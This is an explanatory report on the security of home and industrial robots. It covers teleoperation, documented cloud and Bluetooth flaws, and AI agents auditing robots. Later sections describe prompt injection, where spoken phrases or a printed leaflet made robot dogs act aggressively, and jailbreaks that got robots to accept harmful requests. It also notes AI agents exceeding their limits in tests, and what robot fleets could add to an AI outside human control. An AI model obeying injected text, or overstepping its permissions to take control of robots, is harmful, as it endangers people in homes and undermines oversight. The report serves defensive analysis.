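Companies are openly trying to automate this work, using data from the operators' own sessions. Each session can record the camera images and the operator's movements, and a neural network then learns to predict the movements from the images. 1X describes the networks in an earlier NEO as "trained to predict teleoperated actions directly from raw sensor data". In January 2026, 1X presented its World Model, which is meant to let NEO attempt tasks that nobody has taught it.

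The strongest published result comes from Figure, which tested a new model in September in 30 homes the model had never seen. According to Token Runner, the success rate rose from 9% to 56% when Figure first trained the model on videos of people, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure was testing its own product, but that rule is strict. The result suggests that a specialized model can now do a good part of a home operator's job, but that a person would still have to deal with many failures.

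General AI models suit the lighter jobs better. Berman and colleagues measured at best one command every 2.5 seconds, which is too slow to steer a moving arm the way a person with a headset does. But a model would be fast enough to set a waypoint every five to ten seconds, as Kiwibot's old schedule required, or to tell a stuck shop robot which can to pick up. Poor spatial judgment would still sometimes stop it from doing those jobs.

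No company is known to have replaced all its remote operators with a general AI model. Systems that combine people and models are more likely to come first. *TEAR* already switches between a person and a model, and in the failure-aware system a model corrects the person. If the model handles the easy requests, each operator can look after more robots.

### When an outsider uses an operator's account

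An AI agent could also take an operator's place without the company's consent by misusing the operator's login. There is much less evidence for this, and no published case describes an AI agent driving a robot through a stolen operator account. Researchers have found flaws that let outsiders join live control sessions, but those cases involved people, not AI agents.

A company that replaces its operators with a model can test it first, limit its commands and switch it off, but if an outsider uses a stolen login, the company may not know. Any limits that the robot itself enforces, such as forbidden rooms, would still apply, as would the owner's schedule if the server checks it. An AI agent would also face the same slow responses and awkward robot hands as any other operator, which would make skilled handling difficult but do little to stop it from watching and listening.

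### A way in and a pair of eyes

Teleoperation makes robots less safe in one respect, because the company has to keep the ability to see into a home and move things there. A robot vacuum's cloud account usually gives access to a short list of tasks, but an operator's account gives live control of a robot with hands. The risk grows with the number of operators and the time the connection is open. A connection that opens only after the owner approves a session is much safer than one any employee can open.

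The benefit of remote operation is that a person is watching the robot. In the robot tests described earlier, people caught several errors, including a robot dog heading for a glass door. A remote operator can do the same if the video is good and the delay is short, and can also refuse a strange request. The chief executive of Zeroth, another home robot company, has argued that teleoperation in the home will be necessary for safety. This benefit is plausible, but there are no public figures on how often remote operators notice dangerous behavior or how quickly they stop it.

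The protection that a human operator provides also shrinks as robots improve. An operator who guides one NEO sees everything it does. An operator responsible for 50 shop robots mostly sees the ones that request help, and a robot that doesn't detect its own mistake may never request it. If a company then gives those requests to an AI model, nobody may be watching. The company will probably still keep the remote channel for failures the model can't handle, so homes would have the risk of an open channel with little of that protection.

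## How have connected robots been taken over in the past?

In 2016, criminals took over hundreds of thousands of connected devices, mostly cameras and routers, which can't move. Security researchers have since found similar weaknesses in robots, and in 2026 flaws in several makers' cloud services exposed thousands or hundreds of thousands of machines at once. Strangers have also driven a few people's robot vacuums around their homes. There is no documented case of an intruder using a whole fleet of robots to do physical harm.

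### Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers

A botnet is a set of connected devices that an intruder controls without their owners' knowledge. In late 2016, one called Mirai knocked several large internet services offline. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) traced its growth over seven months to a peak of about 600,000 devices.

Mirai searched the internet for devices that accepted remote logins, then tried a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords, which many owners had never changed. In slides on the same work, Antonakakis and colleagues sorted the passwords by type of device. Cameras and video recorders accounted for 26 (57%) and routers for four. About half the infections were in South America and Southeast Asia.

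Mirai's operators mainly wanted the devices' internet connections. They used them for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many devices send traffic to one target at once so that it can no longer answer real visitors. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* lists home routers, air-quality monitors and personal surveillance cameras among the devices. The French hosting company OVH reported being hit by attacks of more than one terabit per second, the largest on public record at the time. Another attack, on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, cut many people off from Twitter and Netflix for hours.

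The US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from Mirai's creators in December 2017, but other criminals had built their own versions after one of the creators, Paras Jha, posted the source code on a criminal forum in autumn 2016. Jha and another defendant also admitted infecting more than 100,000 further devices, mostly in the United States.

A robot vacuum has an internet connection, so it could in principle serve in a botnet like this without moving. But Mirai's method would not reach most vacuums, because they are behind home routers. An intruder usually has to go through the maker's cloud service, get onto the home network or connect to the robot's own radio from nearby.

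### Carriers in warehouses and hospitals

In 2020, the Spanish security company Alias Robotics reported flaws in transport robots that the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) makes for factories and warehouses. The robots ran on ROS, free software common on research robots, and MiR had left ROS's internal message channels open to every network the robot was connected to. An outsider on one of those networks could take control of the whole robot, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), an entry in a public database of security flaws. Alias Robotics rated this flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. A related entry, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020), covers login details built into the robots' control dashboard.

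An intruder first had to reach the robot's network, either through a wired port or, with the help of another flaw, over Wi-Fi. That would keep out most people on the internet, but not a visitor or a compromised office computer on the same network. The flaw affected models from Enabled Robotics and UVD Robots as well as MiR's own.

Another MiR finding was that the separate safety controller, which brakes the carrier when something gets too close, still had its factory password. An intruder on the network could have used it to replace the controller's program. A separate controller keeps working after a hostile update to the main computer only if the intruder can't reprogram the controller too.

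In 2022, the security company Cynerio found five flaws in the server that directs fleets of Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicine and linen through hospitals. The server didn't properly check who was using some of its functions, so an outsider who could connect to it could have steered the robots and looked through their cameras. Aethon released fixes, and Cynerio reported no attacks on patients or staff.

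### Ecovacs and the strangers in the living room

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025) that an attacker within Bluetooth range, or with suitable network access, could in some cases take complete control of a robot vacuum or mower made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. Some of the vulnerabilities gave access to cameras and microphones.

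CISA's advisory on Ecovacs robots covers several kinds of flaw, including built-in passwords and encryption keys, poor checking of certificates, and software downloads that the robot didn't verify. One flaw, which let an attacker pass off commands as ordinary input, affected twelve listed models, four of them lawn mowers. Ecovacs had updates for all twelve. CISA listed no fix for another flaw, which let an intruder with access to the robot's storage alter or delete the sound files that warn people when the camera is on.

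In May 2024, strangers took control of several Ecovacs robot vacuums in US cities, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that October. A lawyer in Minnesota heard his vacuum shouting racist insults and saw in the app that somebody was using its live camera and remote control. In Los Angeles, a vacuum chased its owner's dog around the house.

Ecovacs said it had found no sign of a break-in to its systems. It blamed credential stuffing, in which intruders try usernames and passwords that have leaked from other websites. When a login works, the server accepts it as valid and passes the intruder's commands on to the robot. A PIN was supposed to protect the camera even then, but researchers had already shown that only the phone app checked it, so an intruder who bypassed the app did not need the PIN. Ecovacs moved to fix this weakness in both the app and the cloud service, and CISA dates the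 cloud fix to December 17, 2024.

These incidents are the clearest evidence that people have maliciously moved robots in other people's homes. The publicly reported cases affected a handful of households, and the intruders seem to have wanted to frighten or offend the owners.

### Three cloud failures in 2026

Three failures in 2026 exposed far more robots. In the table, the DJI details come from Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026) and DroneXL (2026). The Shark details come from Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* and Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The Energize Lab details come from TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

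| Robots | Made public | Robots exposed or seen | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuums | February | Nearly 7,000, in 24 countries | Automatic patches on February 8 and 10; one serious flaw still open on February 17 |
| Shark vacuums | July | 1,517,605 serial numbers seen in one cloud region; 673,816 answered a probe | Fix in Shark's cloud on July 20 |
| Energize Lab's Eiliko companion robots | October | About 68,000, apparently the whole active fleet | No answer from the company to questions about the exposure |

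Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, so he wrote a control program with the help of an AI coding assistant. The program logged in to DJI's message broker with his vacuum's token. The broker was right to accept the token, but it also let him read messages from every other Romo.

Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. He could look up a vacuum by its serial number, check its battery and get a floor plan of the home. He could also access live cameras and microphones. DJI's home battery stations appeared alongside the vacuums because they used the same system.

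DJI had not limited which topics each customer could read. The company pointed out that the connection was always encrypted. That was true, but encryption protects messages on their way to the broker, and here the broker was sending them to the wrong person. Zhan and colleagues cited the case as one of compromised credentials, but Azdoufal needed only his own login.

DJI's first patch didn't reach all of its servers. The company told The Verge that it had fixed the flaw, but shortly afterward Azdoufal showed the publication that thousands of vacuums, including a Verge reporter's review unit, were still sending him live data. Tom's Hardware puts the number of exposed vacuums at roughly 6,700 and reports that DJI patched the flaw within weeks and later paid Azdoufal a $30,000 reward.

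Shark's failure was similar, but its vacuums identified themselves with certificates rather than customer tokens. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found that anyone with a certificate taken from one vacuum could read messages from other Shark vacuums and send them commands. Each certificate worked only in its own region of the Amazon Web Services cloud, which hosts Shark's broker.

The flaw also gave an intruder unusually extensive control, because Shark's vacuums accepted a command that could run any code the sender chose with full privileges. An intruder with access to the broker therefore had almost as much power over a vacuum as one with access to the update server.

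tokay0 tested this only on vacuums that he had bought. He took control of a second machine and watched its live camera. To estimate how many others might be affected, he monitored one cloud region for 24 hours and counted the serial numbers. About 44% of the vacuums gave a reply associated with the command feature. It is likely that many of these would have obeyed him, since his test worked across two different models, but he did not try. The figure of about 674,000 is a count of vacuums that responded, and none of them needs to have been hacked.

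SharkNinja, the company behind Shark, took 141 days to fix the flaw. tokay0 says he reported it on March 1, and that in early July the company promised to give him a completion date by July 10 but never did. He published the technique before the flaw was fixed, and the fix followed within days. Owners didn't have to install anything because SharkNinja made the change in its cloud. Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

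The Energize Lab case involved Eiliko robots, which mostly talk. Azdoufal, who had also found the DJI flaw, could read 13 million conversations between the robots and their owners. More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children. He could also change a robot's memory and how the language model behind it responded.

He tested the changes on an Eiliko belonging to a reporter for The Verge. The robot called the reporter by the wrong name, made up a car crash that had killed both parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. In a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Some of the model's safeguards still worked. When the reporter asked about getting into a stranger's car, for instance, the robot advised against it.

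Azdoufal told The Verge that an attacker could alter the whole fleet at once in the same way. He didn't test that, and the published results from one robot can't show whether Energize Lab's servers would have blocked or noticed a mass change. Still, what a robot says to a child who trusts it can cause harm, even if the robot can't lift anything.

### Unitree's walking robots

Unitree's robots can walk, and some have arms, so an attacker could do more physically with one than with a robot vacuum. Researchers have found several ways to break into them. The first to attract wide attention, in early 2025, was a remote-access service preinstalled on the older Go1 robot dog. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that anyone with the right access key could reach the dogs connected to the service, and they counted nearly 2,000 that had used it. Unitree shut the service down and said that hackers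 had obtained the key illegally.

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published a second flaw, in the Bluetooth feature that connects a robot to Wi-Fi. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots shared one built-in encryption key, and the Bluetooth feature did not properly check what a user typed in, so someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the robot's computer.

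The researchers called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could infect others nearby without anyone's help, and warned of "a robot botnet". But GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) contains an official assessment that an attack couldn't be fully automated, although it confirms that working demonstration code existed. That assessment is a judgment, not an experimental result, so it doesn't refute the researchers. No published outbreak supports them either. Even a working worm could spread only between nearby robots, because Bluetooth has a short range.

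Around the same time, Alias Robotics examined the data that a G1 sends over the internet and concluded that the robot could be used for espionage and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. The company found that the G1 kept connections open to two outside servers and reopened them if they dropped. It measured a combined flow of about 1.4 megabits per second, or about 15 gigabytes a day if sustained.

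The robot sent this telemetry as programmed, so this was not a takeover, but owners who don't know about the transfer can't object to it, whatever its purpose. The data rate was high enough for sound and low-quality video, but the rate alone doesn't show what the robot sent. Alias Robotics described the content as combined sensor data. The company sells robot security, so it benefits from alarming results, but other researchers can also measure the data flow.

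Unitree replied to the September findings with a short public statement. It said it had fixed most of the security and network problems users had reported and would soon send out the updates.

In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, the version of the humanoid sold for research and education. Both reached the computer that controls walking. One needed access to the robot's network, and the other began over Bluetooth.

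The Bluetooth route depended on a failure in Unitree's cloud. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the cloud service held a secret key for each robot and gave it to any user with a valid Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. The missing check removed much of the benefit of replacing one shared key with a separate key for each robot.

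Laflamme also showed, using two robots in one room, that one hacked G1 could pass the attack to another. This is better evidence than the 2025 claim, which only described the spread, but it doesn't show how an infection would spread through dozens of robots at different distances from each other, with different software versions and network connections.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, and he said this blocked the exact attack he had demonstrated. He also said a firmware update released on September 1 reportedly closes the remaining route, though he hadn't tested it. Modern Robotics reports that he praised Unitree's security team for its quick response and received $6,700 in rewards. Unitree's response was clearly better than in 2025, when Makris and Finisterre said the company had stopped answering them.

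### A robot dog with an open control panel

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. Modern Robotics reported on December 4, 2026 that Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, had published an advisory on three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app.

The first flaw let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its control page without logging in, then watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop. The second let an outsider join a live session without the real operator noticing. The third let someone on the local network cut the operator off and prevent them from taking back control.

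The last flaw makes the Vision 60 case unusual because an intruder could lock the operator out, and someone would then have to stop the robot in person. In most of the other cases, the owner could still use the robot while an intruder was connected, and could at least try to stop the robot from the app. INCIBE's advisory lists no fix. The attacker has to be near the robot or already have access to its network, so the flaw doesn't give anyone control of every Vision 60 at once.

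### Counting the known flaws

Individual cases don't show how common these problems are. On December 2, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security company VicOne helped build the database, and its researchers also organize a related event, the Robotic Hacking Village.

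Modern Robotics summarizes the group's first analysis, which used data up to November 16. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only eight required physical access to the hardware.

A minority of those records, 255, are about robots themselves. In 167 of these (65.5%), an attacker could get in over a network without logging in and without the owner doing anything. The group found confirmed fixes for only about half (127), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that this is its own analysis, not evidence of proven attacks.

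The lack of a confirmed fix for 128 records doesn't prove that those flaws are still open, because a manufacturer may have fixed one without announcing it. Each record also counts once, whether the flaw affects ten laboratory robots or a million vacuums. Researchers choose what to study, and they probably spend more time on remote flaws than on ones that require physical access, since remote flaws are more serious and easier to study from a desk.

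The gap between robots and AI software is harder to dismiss. A software company can often publish a fix in a day, but a robot maker may need to test an update on several models and install it on machines that are switched off or offline. Some makers have also gone out of business or stopped supporting older models. The total will probably keep rising in any case, partly because Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2026) and others have begun using AI to audit consumer robots.

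### The check that was missing

DJI, Shark and Unitree made much the same mistake in their cloud services in 2026. Each service correctly authenticated the sender, who had a valid token, certificate or account, but failed at authorization, giving that sender access to other people's robots.

If a service doesn't check who owns which robot, one valid account may give an intruder access to every robot in the fleet, and anyone can get a valid account by buying a robot. A strong password doesn't protect the other owners, because the intruder doesn't need it. This makes the flaw more serious for a fleet than one owner's weak password, which exposes only that household's robots.

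A missing authorization check is also easy to overlook. Engineers testing a new vacuum log in and see whether it cleans the right room, which it does with or without the check. The problem appears only when somebody tries to reach a robot that isn't theirs. All three companies could fix the cloud part of the problem on their own servers by tying each customer's or device's permissions to the right robots.

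Authorization may not be the main weakness in robots generally. The Robotic Hacking Community's figures suggest that many individual flaws require no login, as with the MiR carriers and the Vision 60. These authentication failures usually affect only robots that the attacker can reach on a local network. The fleet-wide cases may also overrepresent authorization failures because these are the ones a curious customer can find with a single robot, as Azdoufal did by accident with DJI's.

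If Ecovacs was right about the reused passwords, better authorization wouldn't have stopped the people who frightened Ecovacs owners in 2024 either. They would have logged in as the owners and had the owners' permissions. A second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, would have been more useful.

### Access to cameras and control of movement

Seeing through a robot's camera is different from being able to move it, though news reports often describe all these cases as takeovers. The difference is partly technical, since a message broker has separate permissions for reading and for sending commands, and a company can set one correctly but not the other.

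The published description of the DJI flaw mostly concerns Azdoufal's access to data, including video, from thousands of vacuums. DroneXL also mentions in passing that he drove strangers' vacuums, but it doesn't say how many, so the article doesn't establish that he could move all 7,000. Shark's flaw allowed both reading data and sending commands, and tokay0 demonstrated each on his own machines.

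Access to robots' data is also much easier to measure than control over their movement. A researcher can count the robots that appear on a broker without changing anything in people's homes. Finding out how many would move on command requires moving them, which would be illegal in many countries and could hurt someone. So the evidence for mass surveillance will nearly always be stronger than the evidence for mass movement, even where both are possible.

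What an intruder can do by controlling a robot's movement depends on the robot. An intruder in a vacuum's account can make it drive around and get underfoot. On the G1 EDU, Laflamme reached the computer responsible for walking, where an intruder might be able to alter the software that keeps the robot upright. That would be more dangerous than making the robot walk around, because a humanoid can injure someone by falling on them. But full control of the computer doesn't provide the skill to use the body well, so an intruder who wanted the G1 to pick something up would face the same difficulties as the models and remote operators described earlier.

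### Demonstrations and crimes

Researchers carried out nearly all the recorded robot takeovers, either on their own machines or with the owner's consent. Mirai was a crime on a huge scale, but the devices it took over weren't robots, and it used them only to send internet traffic. In the 2024 Ecovacs intrusions, attackers did move robots without the owners' consent, but in only a few homes.

No public source documents mass physical misuse of a robot fleet. The closest comparison is probably a September 2022 attack on Yandex Taxi, which uses human drivers. Hackers got into its ordering system and sent dozens of cars to the same address in Moscow, which caused a traffic jam. The drivers were following what looked like ordinary orders. A fleet manager's orders to its carrier robots are similar in that each can be valid by itself, and the harm comes from sending many together.

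One reason for the lack of robot cases may be that they offer criminals little money. Criminals can sell the use of a botnet or blackmail a company whose website they have taken down, but they would earn nothing by crashing a fleet of robot vacuums into furniture. Video from inside homes is worth more to a blackmailer, so the camera flaws are probably the more immediate danger to owners. But the profit motive is little help in predicting what a government, a vandal or an AI system with some other goal would do with the same access.

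The record is also incomplete, because makers rarely publish their access logs and an owner who finds the vacuum in the wrong room will probably assume it malfunctioned. The Minnesota incident came to light because the intruders shouted. If they had only watched, the family might never have found out.

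## Does AI make robots easier to take over?

AI tools have cut the time it takes to find security flaws in a robot from days to hours, and they help people without a security background do some of this work. A robot that uses an AI model to interpret its surroundings also gives intruders a second way in, because it may obey words that a stranger says nearby or prints on paper. In the published cases, though, people chose the target and started the work. No AI agent is known to have taken over a robot fleet on its own initiative.

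### An AI agent examines three robots

The March 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues is the most detailed test of an AI agent against consumer robots. Their agent, CAI (Cybersecurity AI), examined a Hookii robot lawnmower, a motorized Hypershell exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. The agent had access to each robot and the product's name, but no documentation. It looked for ways to connect, tested them for weaknesses and wrote small programs to check whether the suspected flaws were real.

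A human operator guided each assessment and stepped in for safety reasons when the tests reached the makers' cloud services, although the paper's abstract says that the agent found the flaws "in an automated manner".

The team counted 38 vulnerabilities and rated 30 of them critical or high severity. The worst were basic. Some interfaces accepted commands without checking who sent them, one set of login details worked for a whole fleet, and some updates had no proper signature check. From a single mower, the agent reached the maker's message broker, where it found 267 connected robots. The researchers confirmed they could have sent commands to any of them, but they don't report moving any.

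The researchers confirmed most of the findings with working demonstrations, but at least six of the 38 aren't confirmed security flaws. Two came only from reading the exoskeleton app's code. One data leak appeared only once, and one entry was a guess based on a chip's usual factory settings. Two more concern data protection law. Removing these six would still leave 32 findings in three products.

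The claim about speed needs a larger correction. The agent took about seven hours in total, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say these times are approximate and don't come from a controlled comparison. They write in the abstract that the same work would once have taken months, which doesn't fit their estimate of 33 hours. The exoskeleton also allows a real comparison, because a separate, human-led team got similar results on it in about five hours. The time saved is useful, especially to someone who wants to examine dozens of products, but a competent team could already have done this work within a week.

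Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that reported the MiR flaws in 2020. It develops both CAI and a protection system for robots, and the paper argues that robot makers need more AI-based defenses. The company therefore benefits if its agent looks capable and makes robots look easy to hack. However, CAI is open source, so other researchers can repeat the test.

The researchers tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports", and the paper reports no fixes from any of them. The researchers also decided not to request CVE numbers, which identify known flaws in public databases, because they think the system does little to get products fixed. They may be right, but without the numbers, owners will find it harder to check whether a particular flaw has been fixed.

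### What the AI assistant did in the DJI case

To steer his DJI vacuum, Sammy Azdoufal first had to reverse-engineer the format of the messages that DJI's app and servers exchange. He did this with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, according to Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of The Verge's report.

The assistant only helped him understand the messages and build his control program. He could access other people's vacuums because of the missing check on DJI's server. Any program that sent the server correctly formatted messages could have run into the same flaw, whoever wrote it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) saw nothing new in the weakness, writing in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* that "we already knew" connected devices were "horribly insecure".

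The Verge's reporter at first wondered whether the AI had made the robots up, so he got the serial number of a Romo that a colleague was reviewing. Azdoufal typed it in and correctly reported that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. A manufacturer that receives an AI-assisted report has to do similar checks, since a false finding can look as convincing as a real one.

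Lichtenberg takes the case as a sign that coding assistants make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. That is a fair reading if it refers to people with some technical knowledge. Azdoufal is a software engineer who leads AI strategy at a vacation rental company. He isn't a security professional, but he knew enough to ask for the right program and recognize what it had found.

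### Does specialist knowledge still protect robots?

The security company IOActive thinks AI has made robots easier to take over. In 2017 its researchers examined more than a dozen robots and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. To find them, the researchers had to know where to look and how makers assemble a robot's software and electronics. Few people knew this, which gave the makers some protection. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) argues that this barrier is gone, because AI systems now contain the knowledge and anyone can run them.

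IOActive has an interest in this conclusion because it sells security assessments of robots and the article's author contributed to the March study. The article makes two claims, and one has better evidence than the other.

There is better evidence that robots still have the same kinds of flaws as in 2017, including services without a login and unsigned updates. This slightly weakens the argument that AI makes robots easier to take over, because if a robot accepts commands from anyone nearby, an intruder never needed much expertise to control it, just enough patience to find out how it communicates.

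There is less evidence that anyone can now do the work. Security specialists supervised the agent in the March study, so the results don't show what a beginner would have achieved. A better test would give beginners the same robots but let only half of the beginners use an AI agent, as Anthropic did for ordinary programming in *Project Fetch*. There, Claude helped most with connecting to an unfamiliar robot, which is also an early step in examining its security. That makes IOActive's conclusion plausible, but it is still an extrapolation.

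AI also makes it cheaper to exploit flaws that are already public. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced working attacks on published flaws for an average of $2.77 each. When an attack took a specialist days to build, it made little sense to build one for a product with a few hundred users. Now that an attack can cost less than three dollars, small makers can no longer count on attackers ignoring them.

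### A second way in, through the robot's AI model

Prompt injection is the use of text, speech or images to make an AI model follow an outsider's instructions. A robot controlled by an AI model typically sends the model its owner's request along with camera images and sometimes sound, and the model uses all of this to choose the next action. The model cannot reliably tell an order from the owner apart from a sentence on a poster, because it receives both as input to interpret.

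Passwords and certificates don't prevent this attack, because the outsider never logs in and the harmful command comes from the robot's own model, which has permission to move the robot. The attack works only on robots whose model interprets what the robot sees or hears, so it doesn't work on a vacuum that takes fixed commands from an app or a warehouse carrier that follows a list of nodes.

In August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated the problem on a Unitree Go2 robot dog at Black Hat, a large security conference. The dog's decisions came from two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for robots. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the team used only the dog's standard camera and microphone, without stealing a password or changing the robot's software for these tests. Phrases spoken near the dog made it behave more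 aggressively, and BT6 compared its behavior before, during and after. In another test, a printed code made the dog run up to a person and jump.

BT6 sorted the failures into three types. The robot may move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety rules, treat the outsider as its operator, or ignore or reinterpret later orders because of what it heard earlier. The last type is the most worrying for anyone trying to intervene, because a spoken "stop" is unreliable if it has to pass through the same model. In that case, the owner needs a button or switch that bypasses the model.

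In June, iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* described a simpler demonstration, given at a Taiwanese security conference by VicOne, the security company that helped build the database of robot flaws. VicOne had trained a vision-language-action model for a robot dog. When the dog saw a picture of a boxer, it took up a fighting pose, and when it saw a picture of a smiling woman, it drew a heart in the air with its front legs. When a researcher on stage put a printed leaflet in front of the woman's picture, the dog read the text and threw a punch instead of drawing a heart.

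This shows that printed words can outweigh a picture in a model's decision. It is weaker evidence about products on sale, because VicOne chose the robot, trained the model, designed the leaflet and taught the dog the movement it performed. The Black Hat test is stronger evidence, since BT6 used a commercial robot with models from a major developer. Neither account includes a success rate, so the demonstrations establish that the problem exists but not how reliable such an attack would be.

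Each robot also had to see or hear the message, so one leaflet could affect only the robots in front of it, whereas a flaw in a cloud service can affect many at once. But VicOne's chief executive argues that these attacks are harder to prevent than server flaws are to repair, because an owner can't control every piece of text that a robot might see.

Prompt injection can also lead to a conventional takeover. *Skynet Starter Kit*, presented by Qu, Xu and Xiao at the 2025 Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, describes an attack on the AI agent built into Unitree's robots. The agent had enough access to the robot's computer that a successful injection gave the researchers full control of it. The damage from an injection therefore depends heavily on what the model can do. If it can only choose between walking and sitting, an outsider who misleads it can only make the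 robot walk or sit. The researchers separately found a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet.

### When the person giving the orders is the problem

People who can already give a robot instructions may also be able to jailbreak it, which means wording a request so that the model drops its usual refusals. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes researchers' 2024 report that jailbreaks worked on robots. The problem persists in newer models. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that a range of robots refused openly harmful commands but accepted the same kind of request in different words. One commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put a bomb.

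In Robocurve's September tests, GPT-6 Astra attempted most of the harmful acts without any special wording. Different robots, models and tasks could explain why Barez's systems refused direct requests and Astra usually didn't. In both cases, the model would probably do little to stop an intruder who had stolen an owner's login. Barez wants robots to have safety limits that work even when the AI is wrong.

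### The same tools help defenders

A maker can use an AI agent to test its own robot before selling it. Unlike an outsider, the maker has the source code and can legally test a whole fleet's servers.

Recent models also seem good at finding the kind of mistake that exposed the DJI, Shark and Unitree robots. On December 2, Anthropic's security researchers showed Claude finding "logic bugs", such as missing authorization checks, which make software do the wrong thing without crashing. Modern Robotics reports that Claude found 11 of 21 known bugs when the researchers simply pointed it at the code. It also found more than a hundred new ones in one part of Linux, the operating system on many robots. These tests didn't involve robot makers' own code, but authorization code on their servers isn't very different from authorization code elsewhere.

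Makers can use simulation to test for flaws that affect movement. In August, VicOne (2026) released a free extension for Nvidia's robot simulator that lets developers run selected attacks on a virtual copy of their robot and see whether it strays from its task or exceeds its permitted limits. The company drew on a contest at that month's DEF CON. According to The Robot Report, the 16 teams that took part together solved nearly every core challenge, so makers have many attacks to test against.

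Major AI providers also restrict offensive use. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to break into systems without permission. They also train their models to refuse some requests and use filters to catch others. These measures probably stop some careless or unskilled attackers, but the rules are hard to apply when the request is innocent. Azdoufal wanted to control a vacuum he owned, and a provider that blocked such requests would also block hobbyists and repairers. Providers also cannot supervise people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

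### Makers repair more slowly than AI finds flaws

No published series tracks how many robot flaws are found and fixed each month. The available evidence suggests that fixing them takes longer than finding them. In the Robotic Hacking Community's database, confirmed fixes are much rarer for robots than for AI software. SharkNinja took months to make a change in its own cloud, while CAI examined three robots in a working day.

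Robot makers' attitude to security flaws hasn't improved much either. When IOActive reported its 2017 findings to six vendors, four replied. Two promised repairs but never delivered them, and one flaw was fixed more than a year later. Unitree's quick response to flaws in the G1 this summer shows that a robot maker can do better.

A fix also has to reach the robot. When volunteers fix a bug in Linux, the bug stays in a robot mower until the mower's maker builds and sends an update. One robot in the March study still had a component with a well-known flaw from the 2021 CVE list. Publication can increase the risk of attack in the meantime. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research that found attacks become more frequent in the short run after someone discloses a flaw and after a patch comes out.

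However, most flaws never lead to a known attack. Of the 3,906 vulnerabilities the same paper counted in Chinese companies' products, attackers were known to have exploited 63, or about 1.6%. The count covers all kinds of products and includes only attacks that somebody noticed. An attack on a robot vacuum is less likely to be noticed than one on a bank's server. Still, if AI doubles the number of known robot flaws, the number of attacks may rise much less.

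### An agent acting on its own initiative

The March study came closest to showing an AI agent taking over a fleet. The agent got from one mower to a server that could command hundreds. But people had obtained the mower, named it as the target and supervised the work, and they had reasons to stop before any customer's machine moved. In the Black Hat and VicOne demonstrations, people planned the attack, and the AI model was its target.

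AI agents have exceeded their limits in tests that didn't involve robots, so the lack of a case involving robots is weak evidence that one can't happen. Such a case could also begin without a hostile aim. An agent working unattended on Azdoufal's harmless request might have found the same security flaw, and whether it went further would have depended on how its developers had trained it and what its user had allowed it to do.

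## How much would robot fleets add to an AI system outside human control?

Today's robot fleets would add little to what an AI system outside human control could physically do, but their cameras and microphones could let it see and hear inside many homes. Vacuums and warehouse carriers have no hands, while humanoids are rare, unreliable and dependent on people. Robots would add far more if they could maintain themselves and the computers that AI systems run on.

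### RAND's case for concern

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research institute, compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, meaning someone who misuses the access that comes with their job. A robot that cleans an office or carries medicine through a hospital is already inside the building, so whoever controls it doesn't have to break in.

The harm depends on what the robot can do. Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, skilled handling of objects and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable AI model. These capabilities make a robot more useful to its owner but also more dangerous if someone else takes control. Robots with all three might be "one software update or hack away" from carrying out hostile instructions on a large scale.

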